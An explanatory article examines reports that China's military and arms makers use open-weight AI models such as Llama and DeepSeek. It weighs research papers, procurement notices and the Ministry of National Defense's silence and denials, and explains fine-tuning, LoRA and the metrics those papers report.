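# China's Ministry of National Defense and reports that the Chinese military uses open AI models

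## The ministry, the Chinese military and downloadable AI models

Since November 2024, journalists and analysts have reported that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its suppliers build on AI models that anyone can download. The reports draw on research papers, purchasing records and statements by US officials. According to them, the PLA and its suppliers first used Llama, from the American company Meta, and then models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China's Ministry of National Defense has mostly not responded, and its only reply on record about DeepSeek, in June 2025, was a one-sentence rejection. In the United States, the reports have added to a dispute over whether companies should release such models for download.

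### What the ministry is

The Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's troops. The ministry does not. The defence minister mainly represents the armed forces in public and has some duties in mobilisation and defence education, according to the South China Morning Post's explainer *Why the role of Chinese defence minister isn't exactly what it sounds like*. Kang and Wu (2024) pointed out in *A high-ranking military official in China is under investigation* that members of the commission outrank the minister because Party posts carry more power than government ones. Defense One (2024) asked what part a minister outside both the commission and the chain of command could play in talks between operational commanders.

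The ministry and the commission are formally separate, but they overlap a good deal in the work that matters here. Each has an Office for International Military Cooperation, and Sbragia and Allen (2022), in *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*, conclude that the two are apparently one office under two names. According to the ministry's Chinese transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), the ministry held its press conference of 26 November 2026 in the commission's office. The spokespersons are serving officers, usually senior colonels, from an Information Office that *Media Relations in China's Military* describes as a media organ established in 2008 to serve the PLA. Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense Websites* (2025) judges that the propaganda department of the commission's political branch probably runs the Information Office and its website.

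An answer from a ministry spokesperson is about as close as outsiders get to a public statement by the PLA, but the spokesperson may not know which software a given military institute runs.

### How it answers the press

The ministry speaks to the press mainly at a monthly press conference. It began these in 2011 for Chinese reporters only and admitted foreign media from July 2014, as Reuters reported in *China takes step at openness, allows foreigners at defence briefing* (2014). It also holds shorter briefings between them. At one on 13 November 2026, published by the ministry as *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), Senior Colonel Chen Xi took four questions. The ministry also issues stand-alone replies to media queries. *US responsible for failure of defense ministers' meeting at ADMM-Plus* (2024), for example, dealt with a single American allegation on the day it went out.

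Very short answers from the ministry are common, and their record as evidence is mixed. In 2023, when the defence minister Li Shangfu had not been seen in public for a month, a foreign outlet asked whether he was under investigation. The spokesman Wu Qian replied in one sentence that he was "not aware of the situation", according to AP's *China's defense minister has been MIA for a month*. The following June, China announced that Li had been expelled from the Party over corruption. In November 2024 Wu flatly denied a Financial Times report that the next minister, Dong Jun, was under investigation. Dong was still in office two years later, which doesn't prove there was never an inquiry but makes the denial look more reliable than Wu's answer about Li.

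Transcripts appear on the ministry's website and on state media sites. The Chinese text comes first, and state media carried the transcript for 26 November 2026 the next morning. The English text can take two weeks. The ministry's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on October 29* (2026) is dated 13 November and opens with a note that the English is for reference and the Chinese prevails. Occasionally a single answer appears in both languages within the hour, as a ministry reply on Russia did, *国防部:中俄两军将不断丰富深化合作内涵* (2026).

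The English transcripts are also incomplete. At the press conference of 28 November 2024, Wu denied the story about Dong Jun, calling it a "sheer fabrication", according to Kang and Wu. He added that "the rumor-mongers are ill-intentioned", according to DW's *China suspends top military official Miao amid graft probes* (2024). The English transcript, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024), contains neither the question nor the answer. China's foreign ministry once went much further, leaving 14 of 18 questions out of its account of a briefing because they concerned the expulsion of a foreign journalist, according to AP's *China ignores questions on expelled journalist*.

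The website makes checking harder still. In the first half of December 2024, Exovera counted 18 new articles on the English site and 58 on the Chinese one, with only five in common. It also found that early that year the English site had stopped linking to its older articles. A transcript is good evidence of the exchanges it includes, but if it contains no question about Llama or DeepSeek, that is only weak evidence that no reporter asked one. The Chinese text, video of the event and accounts from reporters in the room would all be better evidence.

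### The research bodies and arms makers

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's leading research body. Researchers from two of its institutes helped write the paper about ChatBIT, a military question-answering model built on Llama. The National University of Defense Technology is a PLA university where Li Shangfu earned his first degree.

Norinco and AVIC are state-owned arms makers, and neither is part of the PLA. Norinco, short for China North Industries Group Corporation, is under US sanctions. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes AVIC, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, as one of the country's top defence conglomerates. The chief designer of China's J-20 stealth fighter was a senior executive at AVIC. When engineers at either company publish an experiment with a language model, they show that a supplier is interested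 in it, but not whether any military unit uses the result.

torre.news' *China is betting on an AI-powered army* describes military-civil fusion as the Chinese leadership's policy of breaking down barriers between civilian innovation and military research by drawing universities, private companies and state-owned industry into defence work. Under this policy, a paper or contract with a civilian name on it may still involve military work.

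### What it means to download a model

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, compares its prediction with the actual text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The version of Llama that ChatBIT's makers started from was trained this way on about a trillion word fragments. By the end of training, nearly everything a model can do is stored in its weights. That version of Llama has 13 billion of them, which take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap memory stick.

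The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone who has the file can move it to a computer with no network connection, load it with free software and type in a question. The computer converts the question into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces an answer one fragment at a time, without sending any data to another machine.

The main limit is hardware. One way to ease it is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the 26 gigabytes to about 6.5, with some loss of quality. Cheung reports that PLA experts prioritize small models for front-line use, on devices that can work without a distant server.

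Fine-tuning continues a model's training after the developer has stopped, using a smaller and more specialised set of data, such as a few thousand questions about military terminology, each with a good answer. This changes the weights again, and the model learns the vocabulary and conventions of the new material while keeping most of its general ability. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

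It can also be cheap. Chinese defence researchers have used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin table and A a short, wide one. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama a typical W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold about 82,000 entries between them. Someone adapting the model then trains 0.3 per cent as many numbers for that table. The expensive part, the original training, is what the developer gave away.

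The developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. The site that hosted the file may have a record of the download, but the weights don't send data back to the developer, and one person can pass a copy to another. The developer also cannot recall the model, and a stricter licence or a safer new version has no effect on existing copies. It can still try to enforce the original licence if it learns of a breach and can reach the offender in court, but Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" where the PLA is concerned.

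With ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send in text and get text back. The company can log what users ask, refuse requests, close accounts, block a country or withdraw the model, though people do get around such controls with false identities and intermediaries. This arrangement is a drawback for a foreign military, because its questions would pass through OpenAI's computers and the company could cut off its access at any time.

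DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs an online service, so a report that a military unit "uses DeepSeek" can mean either that the unit runs a downloaded copy or that it uses the online service. A unit could run a downloaded copy without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

### The ministry's line on military AI

The ministry has said little about particular models, but it has a public position on AI in war. Senior Colonel Jiang Bin gave the fullest recent statement of it on 11 March 2026. He is deputy head of the Information Office and became a spokesman in May 2025, as Jiang Chenglong (2025) reported in *New spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense makes debut*.

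A reporter asked about accounts that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had relied heavily on AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The question came amid a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had insisted that the military not use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*.

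In his reply, which the ministry published in Chinese and English as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang objected to unrestricted military use of AI, to using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, to letting it influence decisions in war too much, and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He said all this would erode ethical restraint and accountability and risk "technological runaway", and that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true". China's view, he said, was that "human primacy must be upheld" in military AI. He also said that China opposes using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance, and wants the United Nations at the centre of international rules.

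In the English version, Jiang also says that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese text of the same answer lacks this clause and gives only the general principle that humans should keep the leading role. Xinhua's English report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), put the weapons clause in its first sentence and left out *The Terminator*. The ministry's usual rule is that the Chinese text prevails, which makes the firmer commitment the less authoritative one. A translator may simply have borrowed the clause from earlier Chinese statements, but anyone quoting it as policy should know that it comes from the English version.

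The answer does not describe what the PLA does with AI, but other officials have said more about it. The day before, while presenting the 2026 defence budget, the military's spokesman at the national legislature named "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, as a spending priority for the first time, as Guo (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点*. In June, China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

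In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) call the criticism of the United States hypocritical because the PLA is pursuing AI-enabled warfare too. They also report that PLA writers consistently stress human control and warn against relying too much on automated decisions, which fits what Jiang said. The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against his tone. He condemned *unrestricted* use, and a military can spend heavily on AI without contradicting that. His March remarks also don't address where a model comes from. An officer who questions a Llama-based assistant and weighs the answers before acting would meet Jiang's standard of human primacy, so the remarks can't be read as a denial of the reports about Llama and DeepSeek.

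## Research papers on the use of American models, and the ministry's silence

Two accounts of a Chinese research paper describing ChatBIT came out on 1 November 2024. Pomfret and Pang reported on it for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, covered it in a longer survey of Chinese military and police work with Llama. Cheung told Reuters that the paper was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes.

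### The ChatBIT paper

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) runs to seven pages in *National Defense Technology*, a journal from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Only two of the six authors, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, work at the Academy of Military Sciences, although Cheung credits ChatBIT to researchers from there. Three others, including the first-named, are at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and the model is probably named after the institute's initials. The sixth is at Minzu University. The only funding on the paper's record is a grant from Beijing's municipal natural science foundation. ChatBIT is therefore a joint project of university and military researchers, and the record doesn't show that the PLA commissioned it.

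The authors wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and websites. They wrote that existing language models invented facts too often for that work. They built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online, then compared it with Vicuna-13B, which American researchers had made from a Llama model of the same size. They hoped to extend ChatBIT later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the paper about whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

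Cheung describes two of the paper's examples. ChatBIT accurately summarized the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones when asked about the lab, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a more detailed answer than Vicuna when asked how two Chinese measures of a weapon's worth relate to each other. The model's makers picked these examples, and an analyst could answer the first with a web search.

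### What the training involved

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe their method only as fine-tuning. Cheung cites their paper for low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small correction, BA, to each table of weights. The correction's rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 8, a table of 26.2 million weights needs only 81,920 new parameters.

The saving holds for the whole model. The first 13-billion-parameter Llama has 40 layers, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), and each layer has four such tables in its attention mechanism, the part that relates the words of a text to one another. Correcting all 160 tables takes about 13.1 million parameters, or 0.1 per cent of the model. At two bytes each, they make a file of 26 megabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model's weights. Rank 8 is a realistic choice, since *Towards Adapting Open-Source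 Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used it on a Llama 2 model of the same size to write medical notes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique in *LoRA*. They guessed that adapting a model to a new task changes its weights along only a few independent directions, which a small, low-rank correction can capture. They set B to zero at the start so that training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning requires and got results as good or better. After training, the user can add BA to W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

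Even without this shortcut, training such a model costs little. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the developers' announcement of that model, puts the training cost at around $300, for about 70,000 conversations and one day on eight processors. ChatBIT's dataset is roughly the same size, at 100,000 records, so its training probably cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A university laboratory could pay that without approval from senior officers, which is one reason the model's existence is weak evidence of PLA commitment.

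### What the test measured

Zhang and colleagues scored both chatbots with BLEU and ROUGE, two families of measures that compare a model's answer with a reference answer by counting shared words. BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. ROUGE usually measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest run of words in the same order, allowing gaps. Researchers normally give these scores out of 100. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1, 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L.

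The ChatBIT paper concludes that the model provides more accurate and reliable information. The scores can't support that, because they measure word overlap rather than factual accuracy. Suppose the reference answer is "the laboratory develops drones and radar". A model that answers "the laboratory bans drones and radar" matches five of the six words and gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.83, even though it reverses the meaning. A correct answer, "it builds radar and unmanned aircraft", shares only "radar" and "and" with the reference and gets 0.33. The project aimed to reduce invented facts, but these measures tend to miss a single invented fact in a fluent answer.

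ChatBIT may also have scored higher without knowing more. Fine-tuning teaches a model the vocabulary and phrasing of its examples, so if the reference answers resembled the training data, ChatBIT's answers would share more words with them. Practice in Chinese may have helped too. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report that two-thirds of the first Llama's training data was English web text, and that the Wikipedia portion covered twenty languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. If the test was in Chinese, that practice alone might have produced a gain of two or three points.

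### The 90 per cent figure

Much of the coverage attached a more impressive number to ChatBIT. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, it performed at around 90 per cent of the level of an OpenAI model. Pomfret and Pang had instead written that ChatBIT outperformed other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as "ChatGPT-4". Cheung traces the number to Vicuna, which "allegedly achieved roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance".

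LMSYS, which made Vicuna, claimed that the model had more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. GPT-4, which was not one of the five chatbots tested, scored their answers to 80 questions, giving each answer a mark out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92 per cent of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90 per cent figure, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and said GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

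The 90 per cent figure is an informal score for a different chatbot, Vicuna, on general questions, against a different OpenAI product. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna in word overlap on military questions doesn't show that the figure applies to ChatBIT.

### Which Llama, and which licence

The reports also differ on which model ChatBIT's makers started from. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B and said Meta released it in February 2023. The name and the date can't both be right, because Meta released the first Llama that February and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented its successor in July. Another version of the Reuters story, in Pakistan Today, has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung calls the model "based on Llama 2" but says it was trained on one trillion word fragments and cites the February paper on the first Llama.

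ChatBIT was almost certainly based on the first Llama rather than Llama 2. The figure of one trillion training tokens matches the first Llama, whereas Llama 2 was trained on two trillion, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024). The best available evidence is the Chinese abstract, in which Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals Meta used for the first generation and no "2". Vicuna, the model they used for comparison, was also based on the first Llama. However, Acen (2025) still named Llama 2 in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, eight months after the Reuters report.

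Meta released the two generations of Llama under different terms. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covers the first, allows only non-commercial research and forbids use for "military purposes" and for surveillance or research into it. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* permits commercial use but requires users to follow the separate *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, among others.

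When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Meta cited its acceptable use policy. Because ChatBIT was built on the first Llama, the older agreement seems to apply instead, but the use is barred under either document, since a question-answering system made for the military field serves a military purpose on any ordinary reading. The older agreement ends automatically when a user breaches it and sends disputes to courts in San Mateo County, California. Meta therefore has a legal argument but very little ability to enforce the agreement against an institute in Beijing.

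### Jamming and simulated forces

Llama 2 appears in the work of two Chinese arms makers. Researchers at AVIC, the aircraft maker, used it in a simulation of self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends out signals to confuse an enemy's radar. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the overall jamming parameters, and a second program, trained by trial and error using a numerical reward, made moment-to-moment adjustments. The combination raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 per cent.

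This is closer to combat than anything ChatBIT does, and in that respect it is the stronger sign of military interest. The reward is a score that researchers define to measure the program's success in the simulation, so a 30 per cent rise in reward does not necessarily mean that 30 per cent more aircraft survive. How much the rise means depends on how closely the simulated radar and enemy resemble real ones.

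Researchers at an institute under Norinco, the land-weapons maker, used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in work on computer-generated forces, the simulated units that troops train against. They wanted the model to make these units behave in more varied ways and respond to terrain and enemy movements. Cheung reports their aims and design but no test score.

### Meta's answer

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", according to Pomfret and Pang. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, questioned what the ChatBIT researchers had achieved. She told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of word fragments used to train most models.

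The first answer addresses permission, not whether the use took place. Pineau's doubt about the results is fair given the test scores, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it sounds. The trillions refer to a model's original training, and Meta had already done that and given the model away. Fine-tuning always uses far less data. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama on 70,000 conversations, and in a comparison judged by GPT-4, Vicuna's total score was 694, against 513 for the unadapted Llama. A small dataset can greatly change how a model answers, but it is less good at adding the knowledge an intelligence analyst would want from ChatBIT. Meta also had an interest in playing the matter down, and within days it was opening Llama to American defence users, as heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* reported.

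### Learning from models that nobody can download

In 2026 Reuters turned to American models whose weights are not public. It reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents for a story on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 31 July 2026). Developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers, and fine-tune a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. They do not need access to the teacher's weights. In a civilian example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a Chinese model on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to a later Reuters story in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

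The Jamestown Foundation supplied much of the military material. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drawing on the same review, reports that Cheung analysed more than 60 of the papers and that Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wrote in 2025 that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks.

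Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but anything the unit typed into GPT-3.5 would normally have gone to a server outside its control, which is the risk its researchers were trying to avoid. They may have sent harmless code and kept the sensitive code for the finished model, but Reuters doesn't say.

In another case, less directly tied to combat, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and content moderation. Anthropic replied that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms under Beijing's control, and that it monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards.

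Two further examples involve distillation, but AsiaOne names no American teacher model for either. The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, so that they could analyse video with their communications cut. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. Engineers commonly use distillation to make models smaller, often with their own teacher models, so the figure of "more than 80" does not show how many military projects drew on OpenAI or Anthropic.

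In Cheung's interpretation, Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to teach than right answers. That may be true of other papers among the 60, but the two cases with a named American model are more modest. In one, researchers collected code summaries, and in the other, sample posts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also well behind the best American models by 2025. Still, in the Unit 96941 paper, unlike the Llama papers, a PLA unit describes its own use of an American company's closed model.

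### The ministry's silence

China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters about ChatBIT in 2024, and neither did any of the researchers or their institutions, Pomfret and Pang reported. The ministry held two press conferences that November, on the 15th and 28th, and its English transcripts contain no question about Llama or ChatBIT. The second transcript has 21 exchanges, on subjects from the Indian border to a rescue exercise in Laos. Its closest reference to AI is Wu Qian's praise for the "unmanned intelligent equipment" on display at the Zhuhai air show. The ministry left at least one awkward exchange out of that transcript, so it may also have left out a question about ChatBIT.

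Neither the defence ministry nor the foreign ministry appears to have commented on ChatBIT since. In July 2026 the PLA and the foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters about the military distillation papers. Chinese officials have answered complaints about distillation by Chinese AI developers, but those answers don't address the PLA's research. China has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American firms do the same thing, AsiaOne reports. At talks in Chengdu that July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne.

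The ministry's silence doesn't establish whether the Chinese military uses ChatBIT. The White House, the Pentagon and OpenAI also did not respond to questions about the July 2026 review, and nobody infers much from that. The ministry rarely discusses particular software and had little to gain from answering. It could hardly have denied that the ChatBIT paper exists, since a PLA university had published it. It could have denied that any unit uses ChatBIT, but it may have stayed silent because the claim is true, because the press office didn't know, or because nobody there thought the question worth answering.

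### From paper to use

A published experiment is good evidence that its authors could get hold of a model, thought it worth trying on a military problem, and got something running. By that standard, Chinese military researchers and arms makers have worked with American models, and Meta's denials and doubts don't refute this. The experiments don't establish whether any unit adopted the results. Researchers publish for their careers as well as for their employers, and many prototypes are never developed further. Published papers can also understate military use, because researchers would be unlikely to write openly about a system that worked well on classified networks.

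The papers offer even weaker evidence that the models are useful. Testing whether ChatBIT helps analysts would require giving it to one group and a search engine to another, then comparing the errors in their reports. Neither Reuters nor Cheung describes such a trial.

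## Purchasing records on DeepSeek, and the ministry's denial

Purchasing records are stronger evidence of military use than research papers, because a unit that publishes a tender usually intends to spend money. Reports based on these records tend to conflate three claims: that PLA units run downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, that contractors sell the PLA products built on those models, and that DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, itself helps the military. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, evidence that units and contractors use its models is not evidence that the company helps the military.

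### Hospitals and evacuation plans

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. On 23 March the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using the company's models for non-combat work. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington institute that wants tighter limits on Chinese AI, names the Chinese sources. The Central Theatre Command, the PLA command that defends Beijing, said military hospitals had used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to doctors and plan data storage. Nanjing's defence mobilisation office had issued a manual on using it to help plan evacuations. The state-controlled Guangming Daily had written in February that DeepSeek was playing "an increasingly crucial role" in making the military intelligent.

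The theatre command's account is the strongest evidence, because the PLA command was describing its own hospitals and had no obvious reason to invent the story. The Nanjing manual shows only what one office recommended. Guangming Daily praised DeepSeek when the Party was heavily promoting the company, and it's unclear what use, if any, the newspaper was referring to.

### Counting the notices

A procurement notice is a public document in which a military body states what it wants to buy or has bought. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in such documents from the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025, with some documents counted more than once. The earliest document dates from February 2025. DeepSeek appeared significantly more often than Alibaba's Qwen or ChatGLM, a model family from the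 company Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Haver judged that the PLA had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek quickly, but found that the notices didn't show whether it used the models for intelligence work.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study published that October, found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so fifty notices on DeepSeek would be roughly one in 90,000. That ratio is evidence against the idea that the military has reorganised itself around one model, but it doesn't measure interest in AI, because armies buy far more food and spare parts than software.

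Reuters did its own review the same month. According to its report, as published in The Jerusalem Post, its reporters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to Qwen. Jamestown had given Reuters its study before publication, and Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen. Adding the two totals could therefore count some tenders twice.

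All these figures count requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which reviews thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, treats them as evidence of priorities and ambitions. A request that names DeepSeek shows that the buyer wants it, but the buyer may never sign a contract or may shelve the product after delivery.

### What the buyers wanted

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes several individual purchasing notices. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other buyers wanted to use DeepSeek in a control system for a group of unmanned vehicles and with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

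In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling with "DeepSeek-70B" and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell H100s to China. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which would fit on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Because the laboratory wanted its own processors for models of a stated size, it was almost certainly planning to run downloaded weights.

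The laboratory was probably asking for the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on answers from R1. If so, the laboratory had asked for an American model that a Chinese company had trained further.

The most recent set of notices appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the Republican chairmen of two House committees released on 20 November 2026. The report is mainly about Chinese models in American companies. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes its military findings. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attacking and defending computers. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees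 did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

A March 2025 notice that McFaul and Bresnick had already described contains the same two phrases as the July notice. In it, a military unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range that worked with "DeepSeek and other large models". The July notice could be a later stage of the same purchase, or two buyers may have copied a supplier's brochure. Until someone compares the documents, it's safer to count the two notices as one piece of evidence.

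The committees' other records show military interest in models from several Chinese developers. In October 2024, before R1 existed, a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. That May, a buyer asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The buyer named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models, all of which had to run on an internal network with no internet connection. On 2 July another buyer asked for DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.

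The conditions in the May and July requests support the claim about downloaded models better than any total does, because a model on a network without internet access can't be DeepSeek's online service. The medical request also fits what the Central Theatre Command had said about its hospitals more than a year earlier. Together, the requests and that statement make it very likely that parts of the PLA run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, at least for office and medical work. For cyber attack and command, the public record still contains only requests.

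### What the contractors sell

The clearest case of a product built on DeepSeek comes from TRS, a Chinese data company. According to Haver, TRS wrote in its 2024 annual report that it had based its own "Tuotian" model on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous. It then derived a version of Tuotian for open-source intelligence, and suggested that the version's customers include "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. In March 2025, TRS announced that it had added DeepSeek's R1 and built a model to simulate crises and wars.

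Haver concluded from TRS's claims that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence. The customer list deserves some credit because it comes from an annual report, which is a more serious document than an advertisement. But the list doesn't show how well the product works, and Haver warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. TRS's entire open-source intelligence business brought in 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) in 2024, which is small for a supplier that claims to have added 90 defence customers that year.

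Cheung and Lau found that private firms had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that has permission to do classified work. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are for AI hardware that runs mainly on Huawei chips. DeepSeek may earn nothing from such a sale, because the customer pays for the hardware and the model weights are free.

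State arms makers have been less precise. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support work without a driver at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published V3, the model that R1 builds on, only two months earlier, which is too little time to develop a self-driving vehicle. DeepSeek more likely has some added role, such as interpreting orders, but Reuters doesn't specify one. In May 2025 a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that the team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research, according to Cheung and Lau. Here a supplier directly states that it uses DeepSeek, though for research and not in a weapon.

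In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these claims.

The time given for human planners is odd, because 48 hours works out to about 17 seconds per scenario, and no staff works through a battle that quickly. The system's own time is about five thousandths of a second per scenario, and a large language model usually takes longer than that to produce one word. Unless the researchers ran many copies in parallel, an ordinary simulation program probably did most of the calculating, while DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results. The system may still be useful, but the figure of 3,600 times faster doesn't show how much DeepSeek contributes.

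Chinese contractors were adapting other domestic models before DeepSeek's rise. DataExa, which supplies intelligence software to the PLA, was showing a military chatbot that ran on ChatGLM in November 2023, Haver reports. In October 2024, a Norinco research institute applied for a patent on fine-tuning a ChatGLM-based military model with material including satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. It received the patent in May 2025. It is not publicly known whether the institute built the system.

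### Doubts inside the PLA

PLA authors disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Cheung and Lau report that experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. The experts think V3 suits these vehicles better but reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes complain of uneven response times, results they can't reproduce when a network is under strain, and tests with too few samples to support a conclusion. Other authors worry that open models expose code to attackers, or that officers will come to rely on reasoning they can't inspect.

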